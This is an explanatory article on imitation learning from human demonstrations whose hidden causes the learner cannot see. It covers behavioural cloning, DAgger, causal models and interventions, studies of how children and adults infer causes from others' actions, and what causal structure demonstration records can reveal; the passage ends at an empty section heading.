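# Imitation Learning from Confounded and Non-Interventional Human Demonstrations

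## Imitation learning and the difference between seeing and doing

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of someone else acting. The person or program whose behaviour is recorded is the demonstrator, or expert. The system that learns from the records and later acts in the demonstrator's place is the imitator, or learner. Engineers favour imitation learning for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. A person can show a robot a good grasp in seconds, while a formula that rewards only good grasps is hard to write, as Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Its uses include self-driving vehicles, helicopter flight and video games. Researchers also treat the training of language models as imitation learning, with human text as the demonstration.

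The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a car's speed and the traffic ahead of it. An action is what the agent does in that state, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every state. The reward is the score for a step, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in the task. Unlike a reinforcement learner, an imitator does not observe rewards. It has to come close to the expert's total reward using only observed states and actions.

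### Copying actions, inferring goals, asking the expert

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats imitation as supervised learning. From a set of candidate policies π, the learner picks the one that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means minimising the sum of −log π(action | state) over the records. When there are few distinct states, this amounts to counting. If a driver braked on 90 of 100 visits to some state, the clone brakes there with probability 0.9.

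Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal, then computes a policy that maximises that reward. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this policy can outperform the demonstrator if the learner has some prior knowledge of the reward's form. However, the recorded demonstrations don't fully determine the reward. In one of their examples, a driver's reward is α times the distance to the car in front, with α unknown. Changing α changes the value of every policy but leaves the records the same. The usual response is to assume that the demonstrator performs well and require only that the imitator do at least as well.

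Both methods can learn from a fixed set of recorded expert behaviour, which is called off-policy imitation. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) needs the expert to be available during training. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) first train a clone on the expert's trajectories. They then let the clone act, collect the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these state-action pairs to the existing data, retrain the learner on the whole collection, and repeat the cycle. At the end, they choose the policy that performs best in validation. This is on-policy imitation, since the learner's own behaviour determines which states it trains on.

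### The siren

Suppose a camera without a microphone films a driver. An ambulance siren sounds in half of the recorded moments, independently from one moment to the next. The driver should brake exactly when it sounds, and does. In the footage, the driver therefore always acts correctly but brakes half the time for no visible reason.

A behavioural clone trained on this footage learns to brake with probability 0.5, which matches the recorded frequencies exactly. The probability that the siren sounds and the clone brakes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that there is no siren and it drives on is also 0.25, so it acts correctly half the time. More footage of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a case with the same structure, where a human driver responds to the tail light of the car ahead but the drone filming from above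 does not capture the light. The clone in that case earns half the expert's reward.

What goes wrong is easier to state with a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. It is a set of equations, one per variable, that say how each variable gets its value from its causes and from chance. For the siren:

- U (siren) is 1 or 0 with equal probability.
- X (brake) = U.
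- Y (correct act) = 1 if X = U, and 0 otherwise.

The equations have a direction, since the siren produces the braking and not the reverse. A causal diagram keeps only that information, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here it has three arrows: siren → brake, siren → correct act, and brake → correct act. Because the siren is missing from the data, the convention is to replace it with a dashed two-headed arrow between brake and correct act.

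The notation do(x) means setting a variable to x from outside. Computing its effect involves replacing the variable's own equation with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the recorded data, the siren was on whenever the driver braked, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. Removing the driver's equation makes braking independent of the siren, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5. The same two values hold for driving on. The conditional probability describes what an observer should expect on *seeing* the driver brake, while the do-probability describes what follows from braking. (Whether a real person's action ever counts as such an ideal intervention is a separate question.) A gap between the two is called confounding when a common cause of the action and the outcome produces it. The siren is a hidden confounder, specifically an expert-observed one, because the driver hears it and the imitator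 does not.

The difference between seeing and doing can also reverse the ranking of two treatments. In a clinic that Bareinboim and colleagues describe, patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to everyone at 0.8 or above and treatment B to the rest. In one version of the example, A cures patients younger than 0.4 and B cures only those younger than 0.2. The records then show that nobody on A recovers and a quarter of those on B do. If given to everyone, however, A would cure 40 per cent of patients and B 20 per cent. A learner that has no access to ages and picks the treatment with the better record would therefore choose B, the worse treatment.

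Diagrams also show which variables carry information about which others. The rule for determining this, d-separation, applies to each path between two variables, and paths can run with or against the arrows. Information flows along brake ← siren → correct act until someone learns whether the siren sounded, which closes the path. A path through a variable where two arrows meet head to head is closed until someone learns the value of that variable or of something it affects. For example, the clone brakes based on a coin flip, so its braking alone reveals nothing about the siren, but anyone who also learns that braking was right can deduce that the siren was on. If a set of known variables closes every path between two others, it d-separates them, and the diagram guarantees that they are independent given that set.

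A quantity is identifiable when the recorded data and the causal assumptions together fix its value. The effect of braking in the siren example is not identifiable. A second street, where either act is always correct and the driver brakes on a coin toss, would produce the same footage, even with a column recording whether each act was correct. It also fits the same diagram, because an arrow permits an influence without requiring one. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 on this street and 0.5 on the original, and an observer could not determine from any amount of footage which street was filmed.

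### Three questions about one record

A demonstration raises three separate questions: what the demonstrator did, what would happen if someone else did it, and why the demonstrator did it. The footage shows only that the driver braked half the time. It does not determine what would happen if another driver copied that, as the two streets show. It also fits a driver who gives way to ambulances as well as it fits one who brakes on a whim. An inverse reinforcement learner with only the camera's view could reasonably infer that the driver does not care whether the car brakes, which is false.

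Behavioural cloning copies what the expert did and relies on good consequences following. They do follow if the imitator sees everything the expert used. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that copying the expert's action probabilities given the imitator's inputs earns exactly the expert's expected reward if there is no hidden confounding and those inputs include every recorded variable on which the expert's action directly depended. This is because the clone replaces the expert's equation with a duplicate that has the same inputs, which leaves the whole model unchanged. With a microphone as well as the camera, the clone learns to brake with probability 1 when the siren sounds and 0 when it does not, which is always correct.

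Much of the imitation literature makes this assumption implicitly, but it can easily fail in practice. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues note in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) that a human demonstrator often has more sensory input than the robot learning from the demonstration. Similarly, a physician may know things about a patient that are never recorded in the chart. Despite such a mismatch, in some causal diagrams a policy computable from the data is still guaranteed to match the expert's performance, which is then called imitable.

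### Covariate shift and compounding error

An imitator that sees everything the expert saw can still fail, because its own actions affect what it sees next. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a feedback loop. A small error takes the imitator into a situation that the expert rarely or never entered, where it has little data and is more likely to err again. Covariate shift is the general term for a difference between the situations in the training data and those the imitator meets when it acts.

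Ross and colleagues bounded how much worse than the expert the clone can do. Suppose each of T steps has a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that *the expert* visits. The clone's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Roughly, the clone might first go astray at any of the T steps, each with a chance of about ε, and may then incur the full cost on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. If ε is instead a policy's error rate in the states that *it* visits, which is the rate DAgger trains it to reduce, the excess is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over straight afterwards. If the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the bound is Tε.

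With a horizon of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the upper bound is 10 extra mistakes for cloning and 0.1 for DAgger. Doubling the horizon raises these bounds to 40 and 0.2. Mistakes can actually grow quadratically, as in an example by Matti Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite. In it, a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, so one wrong output makes the following ones wrong until another error cancels it. His formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps at the same error rate.

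The experiments are consistent with this. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned from screen images to imitate a human steering around a track floating in space. Training on more human laps did not reduce the controller's falls, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of new data per round, the controller never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never demonstrated how to get free.

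DAgger can lose its advantage where one wrong action does lasting harm that even the expert cannot undo, because u can then be as large as T, which makes the linear bound quadratic again. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee requires a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and a candidate policy that does well in the visited states. Labelling every state also takes much of the expert's time, so later variants use the expert only in unfamiliar or risky states.

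Cloning is also not always as bad as T²ε suggests. That bound takes the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how many recorded trajectories a good clone needs. They found that the clone's shortfall grows only linearly with the horizon if the learner minimises the logarithmic loss given above, the expert is deterministic, one policy applies at every time step and the expert's policy is among the candidates. Under those conditions, querying the expert brings no general improvement. Cloning can do much worse in the setting Sriraman and colleagues studied, where the expert acts at random with a small probability at each step and the imitator must match the expert's error-free version. Once that probability exceeds roughly 1/T, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows exponentially with the horizon, but a learner that queries the same noisy expert in its own states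 needs only polynomially many. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as steering angles, errors can compound exponentially even in a physically stable system.

Foster and colleagues' condition that the expert's policy be among the candidates fails in the siren example, because no policy that takes only the camera's view as input can brake exactly when the siren sounds. DAgger does not fix this. An expert who reviews the clone's drive hears the sirens and labels half of the moments "brake", but the recorded inputs are no different in that half, so a learner trained on the enlarged dataset still brakes with probability 0.5. However many labels the expert supplies, the learner's error rate in the states it visits stays at one half, so it makes T/2 mistakes on average over T steps.

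## Whether a person's action counts as an ideal intervention

Demonstrators rarely act from outside the system in the way the notation do(x) represents. A driver who brakes for a siren, for example, is responding to what makes braking correct. How much an observer can learn from a recorded action depends on how close it comes to an ideal intervention, which sets one variable, affects the outcome only through that variable, and is independent of the outcome's other causes.

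### The conditions and how people break them

The definition follows the philosopher James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003), which Waldmann and Hagmayer, in *Seeing Versus Doing*, use alongside related work by Pearl and others. Suppose a person does something to a variable X, and an observer wants to know how X affects an outcome Y. The action is an ideal intervention on X if it meets four conditions:

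- It causes X to take its value.
- It controls X completely, so that X's usual causes have no influence while the action lasts.
- It affects Y only through X.
- It is statistically independent of Y's other causes.

A barometer's reading normally depends on air pressure, which also affects the weather. If someone turns the needle to "storm" on a whim, that action meets all four conditions. The reading then gives no information about the air pressure, and the weather is unaffected.

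Human actions can fail any of these conditions. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected crossing button does not cause the light to change, even if it changes a moment later. More often, a person has partial control, as when a driver holds the wheel straight but a crosswind also affects the car's direction. Many actions also change several things at once. A nurse who brings a painkiller may also sit with the patient, and if the pain eases, nobody can tell from the chart whether the drug or the nurse's company helped.

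An action breaks the independence condition when the person bases it on something that also predicts the outcome. If someone turns the barometer needle to "storm" only after seeing dark clouds, they still control the needle completely, and the needle still has no effect on the weather. But storms will tend to follow, so an observer who treats these settings as ideal interventions will conclude that the needle causes storms. The physicians who chose treatments based on age broke the same condition. This is the most important failure for imitation learning, because much of an expert's skill is fitting actions to circumstances that also affect the outcome.

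Whether an action qualifies also depends on which outcome the observer is studying. The siren has no influence on a car's stopping distance, so the driver's braking can serve as an ideal intervention for someone studying the brakes, but not for someone studying when braking is correct. Lagnado and Sloman (2002) make the related point in *Learning Causal Structure* that an intervention in Pearl's account is well defined only relative to a particular causal model.

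### Hard and soft interventions

The operation do(x) is a hard intervention because it removes every arrow into X. Pearl calls this graph surgery, as Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) note in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*. A soft intervention changes how X gets its value but leaves at least some of its usual causes in place.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure is X = 120 + S, where S is 20 for people who eat a lot of salt and 0 for everyone else. A hard intervention might set X to 110 for all patients. A drug that lowers pressure by 10 points is a soft intervention, since it gives X = 110 + S. A treated patient with a pressure of 130 must still be eating a lot of salt. If salt also damages the heart directly, comparing treated patients with high and low pressure mixes this damage with the effect of pressure. But if a coin toss decides who gets the drug, and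 the drug affects the heart only by lowering blood pressure, comparing treated with untreated patients shows the effect of the 10-point reduction. So a soft intervention can be informative if it meets the other conditions.

Real cases are often less clear-cut than textbook ones. Ambuehl and colleagues describe the American draft lottery as an intervention on military service, because it separated service from usual causes such as social background. Strictly speaking, it was a soft intervention, because some men with unlucky numbers never served and other men volunteered.

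An intervention can also be hard without being ideal. The person who sets the barometer after looking at the clouds has complete control of the needle, so the action meets the control condition, but it fails the independence condition because it depends on the clouds.

### Two readings of a button press

A machine has two buttons, A and B. An observer thinks it equally likely that A alone starts the machine and that both buttons are needed. A person who knows the machine presses both buttons, and it starts.

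The ideal-intervention reading uses only what followed the action. For a hypothesis h, an action a and an effect e, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | a, e) ∝ P(e | a, h) × P(h).

The machine was certain to start under either hypothesis, so the odds stay at 50:50.

The intent reading also takes into account that an informed person chose the action for a purpose. It adds the action likelihood, P(a | h), which is the probability that this person would press both buttons if h were true:

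P(h | a, e) ∝ P(e | a, h) × P(a | h) × P(h).

Suppose such a person would press both buttons with probability 0.1 if A were enough, and with probability 0.9 if the machine needed both. The products are then 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Dividing the second by their sum gives a probability of 0.9 that the machine needs both buttons. The observer learns this from a single press, even though that press was uninformative as a physical experiment.

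The two readings agree when the action likelihood is the same under every hypothesis, as it is for someone who has never seen the machine or who decides by tossing a coin. The action likelihood also cancels for a learner's own actions, because choosing them gives the learner no new information. For an informed person, the machine's wiring plays the same role as the siren, because it influences both which buttons the person presses and whether the machine starts.

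Either reading can cause errors when applied to the wrong demonstrator. An observer who applies the intent reading to someone pressing buttons at random becomes 90 per cent confident without any evidence. An observer who applies the ideal-intervention reading to an expert only loses information in the button example, but in the siren example wrongly concludes that braking is always correct.

An observer who is unsure how much the person knows can average over the possibilities. Suppose there is an even chance that the person is informed, and that an uninformed person would press both buttons with probability 0.25 under either hypothesis. The probability that the person presses both is then 0.575 if the machine needs both and 0.175 if it doesn't, so the probability that the machine needs both falls from 0.9 to about 0.77.

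### Bayesian models of purposeful action

The values 0.1 and 0.9 were simply given. Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Cause and Intent*, derive such numbers from a theory of how people choose. In their model, the observer assumes that the person acting knows the true causal structure, S. This person gains a reward from each event she wants and pays a cost for each thing she does. If U stands for her rewards and costs, the probability that she chooses action a is

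P(a | S, U) ∝ exp(β × expected payoff of a).

When the parameter β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β increases, she maximises her payoff more consistently. The observer multiplies the probability of her choice by the probability of the observed events and by the priors on S and U, then sums over the goals she might have had.

Goodman and colleagues use a reward of 6 and a cost of 1 per press in their simulations. This example applies those values to the two-button machine and assumes that the machine is reliable and the observer knows that she wants to start it. Pressing both buttons gives a net reward of 4 under either hypothesis. Pressing A alone gives 5 if A is enough, but −1 if the machine needs both. With β = 2, she presses both with probability 0.12 if A is enough and almost 1 if both are needed, so an observer who sees her press both assigns a probability of 0.89 to "both needed".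 With β = 1, she makes more mistakes, and that probability falls to 0.78.

In the simulations, the observer also considers whether B alone, either button or neither might cause the effect. With even priors on each button's link to the effect, the model clearly favours the hypothesis that both are necessary, whereas a version without the action likelihood cannot separate the alternatives. But when the prior probability that B has any effect drops to 0.15, the model favours A alone. The inference also assumes that the person is knowledgeable, which the authors acknowledge is not always true.

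Shafto, Goodman and Frank get a similar result in *Learning from others* without penalizing extra presses. They consider four equally likely hypotheses: A alone works, B alone works, both are necessary, or neither does anything. A knowledgeable person picks at random among the actions that would achieve the goal. If both buttons are necessary, pressing both is the only action that works, so its probability is 1. If A alone is enough, pressing A and pressing both would each work, so each has probability 1/2. When the person presses both and succeeds, the physical evidence alone gives the three remaining hypotheses a probability of 1/3 each. Taking into account how likely the person was to choose that action raises "both necessary" to 1/2 and lowers the other two to 1/4 each. The inference is weaker than in the model with a penalty because this person has no reason to avoid an unnecessary press.

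Knowing someone's purpose does not always help. In another of their examples, a man who loves squeaking noises pulls a knob on a complicated toy, and it squeaks. An observer who wonders whether the toy has one effect or two stays at even odds on both readings, since the man would have been equally likely to pull the knob in either case. (Deliberate teaching would change this.)

Most earlier models of causal learning do not explain the demonstrator's choice of action. Goodman and colleagues make this point about work on causal Bayes nets (causal diagrams with probabilities attached), including Pearl's framework and the account of children's learning that Alison Gopnik and others built on it. Shafto and colleagues describe two forms of the omission. Some models ignore actions and represent only the probability of the observed events. Standard Bayesian models of causal learning let effects depend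 on actions but treat the actions as random, which amounts to assuming they are ideal interventions.

### Where people treat actions as interventions

Adults can distinguish observing a state from causing it, even when they have learned only from observation. Waldmann and Hagmayer gave 50 students a fictional account of substances in chimpanzees' blood, with records of 20 animals. All the substances were elevated in half of the animals and normal in the other half. Some students read that a common cause raised both histamine and another substance, sonin. Others read that histamine raised sonin through a chain of reactions. All the students then estimated how many of 20 new animals would have elevated sonin, either after an examination had found elevated histamine or after a doctor had raised histamine by inoculation.

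| Causal story | Histamine found to be raised | Histamine raised by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 17.4 (correct: 20) | 8.5 (correct: 10) |
| Chain | 17.4 (correct: 20) | 17.7 (correct: 20) |

The students had never seen an animal with raised histamine and normal sonin, yet those given the common-cause story correctly expected about half of the inoculated animals to have this combination. A second experiment, with 48 students and less regular data, produced the same pattern. For a common cause, the averages were 14.8 for seeing and 9.0 for doing, and for a chain they were 13.7 and 14.0. Students did worse when the doctor *lowered* a substance. In the common-cause story of the first experiment, they expected 4.8 animals with raised sonin, when the correct answer was 10.

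These questions describe a nearly ideal intervention because the doctor inoculates all 20 animals, so the choice of animals gives no information about their health. The results show that people can treat an action as an ideal intervention when that is appropriate, but not whether they also do so when someone picks which animals to treat.

People find it harder to use interventions to work out an unknown causal structure. Lagnado and Sloman asked 33 undergraduates to discover how temperature, pressure and a rocket launch were related. The true structure was a chain from temperature to pressure to launch. Each student did two tasks with different cover stories. In one they observed 50 trials, and in the other they set one variable themselves on each of 50 trials. After observing, most chose a model in which the two variables caused the outcome independently. After intervening, the correct chain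 was the most popular answer, though most students still got it wrong. Nineteen of the 33 recognised after intervening that temperature made no further difference once they knew the pressure, compared with eight after observing.

The same students did not fully separate their own interventions from the system's normal behaviour. In the true model, pressure is never high when the temperature is low. But a student who set the pressure to high would see a low temperature about half the time, because setting the pressure cut its link to the temperature. When students were asked how likely high pressure was at low temperature, their average answers were close to the frequencies they had seen, instead of zero. They may have failed to discount their own interventions or, as the paper suggests, taken the question to be about how often the two had occurred together.

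Very young children seem to learn causes more readily from people than from events that happen by themselves. In *Learning About Causes From People*, Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik (2012) ran four experiments on whether 24-month-olds give special weight to the results of other people's deliberate actions. The toddlers watched an adult do the same thing with two objects, only one of which produced an effect some distance away. When given a turn, they used the effective object and looked to where the effect would occur before it happened. Toddlers had more difficulty when no person produced the events. In *Mind the Gap*, Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) similarly note that toddlers easily learn that one event predicts another, but only in a few contexts do they try to produce the first event to bring about the second, such as when an agent starts the sequence or someone describes it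 in causal language.

Copying an adult's movements does not fully explain this preference. In a study that Meltzoff (2007) describes in *Infants’ Causal Learning*, 18-month-olds saw three still views of a dumbbell-shaped toy: assembled, in two pieces, and assembled again. The children later pulled the toy apart significantly more often than a control group if a person had been holding it in each view, without visibly doing anything, but not if nobody had been present. In another study, 15-month-olds saw the toy pulled apart by hidden magnets, and then pulled it apart themselves no more often than usual. Half of them put it back on the same spot several times, apparently expecting it to come apart there.

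This preference for human causes makes some sense if a person's action is treated as an ideal intervention. Two events that occur together without anyone acting may have a hidden common cause, but a person's action is less likely to share a cause with the effect. Woodward distinguishes learners who understand only the effects of their own actions, learners who also understand the effects of other people's actions, and learners who recognise the same relations in nature with no agent involved. Meltzoff suggests that children up to about 18 months belong to the second group.

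Toddlers can also learn which of two unreliable causes works more often. In *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*, Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik had an adult place two objects on a box in turn. One object released a marble from a dispenser on four of six attempts and the other on two of six. When it was their turn, 23 of 32 toddlers chose the more reliable object, compared with about 16 expected from guessing. In a second experiment, both objects released four marbles, but one took six attempts and the other twelve. Here, 22 of 32 toddlers chose the object with the higher success rate.

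That second result suggests that the toddlers learned from outcomes, because the adult had used the worse object twice as often. A child who assumed that the adult knew which object worked and preferred it should have chosen the object used more often. However, the experiment does not establish that toddlers calculate proportions. As Waismeyer and colleagues acknowledge, toddlers would make the same choice if they simply avoided the object with more failures.

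### Where people reason about intent

Failed actions separate the two readings because the intended effect never occurs. Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying to pull apart a toy dumbbell, but his hands slipped off the ends. The only physical evidence was that pulling this way had not worked. The children still pulled the toy apart significantly more often than those who had seen no attempt, and they used grips the adult had not shown them. They did not infer a goal when a mechanical device with pincers slipped off in the same way, but they copied the result when the device succeeded. Children can see a successful result in the toy itself, but they can learn from a failure only if they assume there was a purpose behind it.

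Goodman and colleagues tested the intent reading directly with short written scenarios. In one, a co-worker at a plant nursery pours a yellow and a blue liquid on dying flowers at the same time, and the flowers recover. Fifteen adults divided $100 among five explanations: the yellow liquid alone, the blue liquid alone, either one, both together, or neither. They bet significantly more on "both together" than on any other explanation. In another version, the reader finds the liquids among the co-worker's supplies and pours them. Bets on "both together" were significantly lower in this version, and no longer significantly above those on "either one".

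Physical plausibility also mattered. When the co-worker *drank* the yellow liquid and poured the blue one on the flowers, participants bet less on the combination. Plausibility ratings explained 43 per cent of the variation in these bets, and the relationship was gradual, as the model predicts. However, the sample was small, and the main tests treat the 45 answers in each condition as independent even though each participant gave three.

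A larger study suggests that people extend this reasoning to machines. In *Learning from Agentic Actions*, Teo and Ong (2021) showed 171 adults one of three animations. In two of them, a human or a robot vacuum cleaner pushed a blue box and then a pink one, and a door opened nine seconds later. Participants who saw the human gave more weight to "blue, then pink" as the cause, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The robot was meant to seem unintentional, but participants rated its intention to open the door at 5.66 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.38 for the human.

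In the remaining animation, the human pushed the blue box and the robot pushed the pink one. Participants favoured the blue box more strongly than the other groups did, as expected if a person's choice is better evidence than a robot's. But the ratings for "both boxes" did not differ significantly across the three animations. Teo and Ong's model matched the robot and two-agent results only when they allowed the robot some intention and the pair some cooperation, with weights fitted to the same data. A simpler explanation, they suggest, is that people may just tend to assume that everything they saw was necessary.

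### Copying unnecessary steps

Children often copy actions that contribute nothing to the result. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult performed a series of actions, one of them visibly pointless, to retrieve a prize from a transparent puzzle box. Children repeated the pointless action too, while chimpanzees left it out. One proposed explanation is that children automatically register an adult's deliberate actions as causes. Goodman and colleagues argue that the intent reading explains this over-imitation without a special mechanism. If a child knows little about how boxes work and assumes that the adult does, the best explanation for an odd extra step is that the box requires it.

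Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children’s imitation of causal action sequences*, tested whether evidence from repeated demonstrations could reduce such copying. An experimenter told 81 children, aged about three to five, that she did not know how to make a toy play music. She then tried five sequences of three actions. For one group, only the sequence ABC worked. For another, any sequence that ended in BC worked. For the third, all the sequences ended in C and all worked. Buchsbaum (2013) gives the counts in *Learning Causal Structure in Social, Statistical and Imagined Contexts*.

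| What the child saw | Copied a successful sequence in full | Only BC | Only C | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ABC worked | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Every sequence ending in BC worked | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Every sequence worked | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

Seven children in the middle group produced just BC, which they had never seen anyone do. Eight in the last group reduced the sequence to C. So children were using the pattern of successes and failures to decide which steps to leave out. Even so, 18 of the 54 children in these two groups copied a full sequence from someone who had said she was guessing.

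The model that Buchsbaum and colleagues fitted to these choices has no likelihood term for the demonstrator's choice of actions. A hypothesis gets a likelihood of 1 if it is consistent with every demonstration and 0 if it is not. But the prior includes a parameter for how strongly children expect adults to avoid irrelevant actions, and its best-fitting value was substantial. With the fitted values, a three-action sequence has a prior probability of about 0.31 of being a cause, compared with 0.10 for a two-action sequence and 0.03 for a single action. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93. This suggests that the children combined evidence from outcomes with a general assumption that adults act efficiently. In a follow-up experiment, children copied the full sequence more often when the demonstrator was a knowledgeable teacher.

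Toddlers may not yet take a demonstrator's knowledge into account in the same way. Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, showed 42 children aged 18 to 30 months two actions that ended with a puzzle box releasing a sticker. Only the second action was necessary. The demonstrator performed them absent-mindedly while reading a clipboard, watched the box and picked up the sticker, or addressed the child as a teacher would. The toddlers copied the unnecessary action more often if it involved the puzzle box itself than if it involved an unconnected box. The demonstrator's apparent intentions made no difference. Children aged three to five had distinguished between the demonstrators in an earlier version of the task.

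With only about 14 toddlers per type of demonstrator, the study could have missed a modest effect. The finding is also compatible with 18-month-olds recognising what an adult was trying to do with the dumbbell. A child can recognise a goal by assuming only that the action had one, but to infer that an extra step was necessary, the child must also consider what a knowledgeable person would have done if the step were unnecessary.

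## What causal structure can be learned from records of people acting

A person sits next to a button and a lamp. In half of the records, the person presses the button and the lamp comes on. In the other half, neither happens. Let X be 1 if the person presses and L be 1 if the lamp is on. Two structural causal models fit:

- Working button: X is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and L = X.
- Dummy button: an unseen signal U is 1 or 0 with equal probability, X = U, and L = U.

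Both models produce exactly the same records, but P(L = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 if the button works and 0.5 if it is a dummy, because the lamp then follows the signal whatever happens to the button. The records also fit a person who presses whenever the lamp comes on. They therefore don't determine the causal diagram, whereas in the siren example the diagram was known and only the size of an effect was in doubt.

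More records of the same kind don't help distinguish the two models. Each record has probability 0.5 under either model, so n records have probability 0.5ⁿ under both, and Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the models unchanged. The records do show that P(L = 1 | do(X = 1)) is at least 0.5, because in the half of cases where the person would have pressed anyway, forcing a press changes nothing and the lamp comes on. They don't show what a press would do in the other half, so any value from 0.5 to 1 fits the data.

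*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states that, in general, the distribution of observed data does not determine the effects of interventions without causal assumptions. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the linear regression case. Suppose a student's mark is y = βx + δz + noise, where x is hours of study and z is unrecorded aptitude. If each extra hour goes with a change of c in aptitude, a regression of marks on hours estimates β + δc instead of β. With β = 1, δ = 10 and c = −0.3, an hour of study adds one mark, but the estimate is −2.

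Records of actions are enough to show what actions cause when the learner sees the full state and nothing unobserved affects both action and outcome. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) notes that an ordinary predictive model can then learn these effects, given enough data on the relevant actions and states. For the lamp, however, assuming that there is no hidden signal rules out a dummy button without testing for one.

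### What can break the tie

One remedy is variation in the person's behaviour that is unrelated to the signal. Suppose the person decides by coin toss on one occasion in ten. With a dummy button, press and lamp will disagree in 5 per cent of records. A single disagreement rules out a working button, and 100 records without one are about 170 times as likely with a working button as with a dummy. This assumes that the coin-toss decisions are ideal interventions. Even then, most records remain misleading, because with a dummy button the lamp would still be on in 95 per cent of the cases where the person pressed. An observer who knows which presses the coin decided can look at those alone and find the correct figure of 50 per cent.

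*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) tested the value of random variation in agents' actions in three simulated coordination tasks. In one, two agents have to get past each other in a corridor too narrow for both at once. Each agent followed an expert policy with probability 1 − σ and moved at random with probability σ. As σ rose from 0.01 to 0.99, an algorithm recovered more accurate causal diagrams from the records in every task. Models of the environment learned from the more random records also predicted better when the agents switched to an adversarial policy, with errors up to a hundred times smaller.

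The better diagrams don't seem to explain the better predictions. At a fixed σ, the correlation between the two disappeared, and a network that used no diagram did as well as one that did. Random moves could also disrupt the cooperation that the learner needed to observe, and they did not prepare it for rearranged layouts. Its error on those layouts was 1.9 times its error on the original layout at the lowest σ and 5.3 times at the highest. Ghosh also assumes that hidden intentions affect the next state only through the recorded actions. The dummy button violates this assumption because the signal reaches the lamp directly.

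Records of people experimenting contain deliberate variation, so they support causal conclusions if the experimenters chose their tests without private information about the outcome and the records include the failures. Such records can also be combined with ordinary ones. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies this combination for users choosing between language models, where a user's unrecorded state affects both the choice and how well it turns out. Randomised trials, together with simulated outputs from each model, identify the effect of the choice, and the logs of ordinary use only make the estimate more precise. The proof requires that the user's hidden state does not affect the output once the prompt and model are fixed, and that the choice matters only through the output.

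Timing can rule out some explanations. If the lamp comes on a second after each press, it cannot have prompted the press, but a hidden signal could still have reached the person first and the lamp a second later. Knowledge of the mechanism can also reveal which variable causes the other. Suppose a dial X and a lamp's brightness Y each have random noise with variance 1, and Y = 2X + noise. X then has variance 1 and Y has variance 5. If brightness drove the dial, with the same noise, X's variance would be at least as large as Y's. Inferring the direction from passive records in this way requires assuming a linear relation, equal noise and no hidden common cause.

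An outside disturbance can reveal causal structure even when nobody records what it hit. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, studied a system of three lights in which light 1 sets off light 2 one step later. In the chain version, light 2 then sets off light 3. In the fork version, light 1 sets off light 3 directly after two steps. If lights 2 and 3 never flash on their own, both versions flash in the order 1, 2, 3 with identical timing. A disturbance that sets off light 2 alone distinguishes them, because light 3 follows only in the chain. The observer needn't know about the disturbance in advance, but has to assume that it did not also hit light 3.

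Lansdell trained a neural network to identify the right version after ten observations, rewarding it for correct answers. When the lights were shown as blurred pixels in an image, the network learned to do this in every condition except the one without disturbances. It needed a few thousand trials when the image marked the disturbances or the network caused them itself, and nearly fifty thousand when they were unmarked. Unmarked disturbances would not be enough for the button and lamp, because a press without light could mean either that someone forced the press of a dummy button or that someone switched off a working button's lamp.

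Finally, someone can explain that the button isn't connected. This settles the question if the speaker knows the wiring and tells the truth. Language models train on a great deal of such testimony. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that they absorb patterns in how scientific writers describe causes, and that these patterns match real causes because the writers understood those causes. But *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* points out that a correct causal diagram without accurate frequencies also leaves the effects of interventions undetermined. A doctor who knows only that a drug affects recovery, for instance, cannot tell how many patients it will cure.

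### Learning how to experiment

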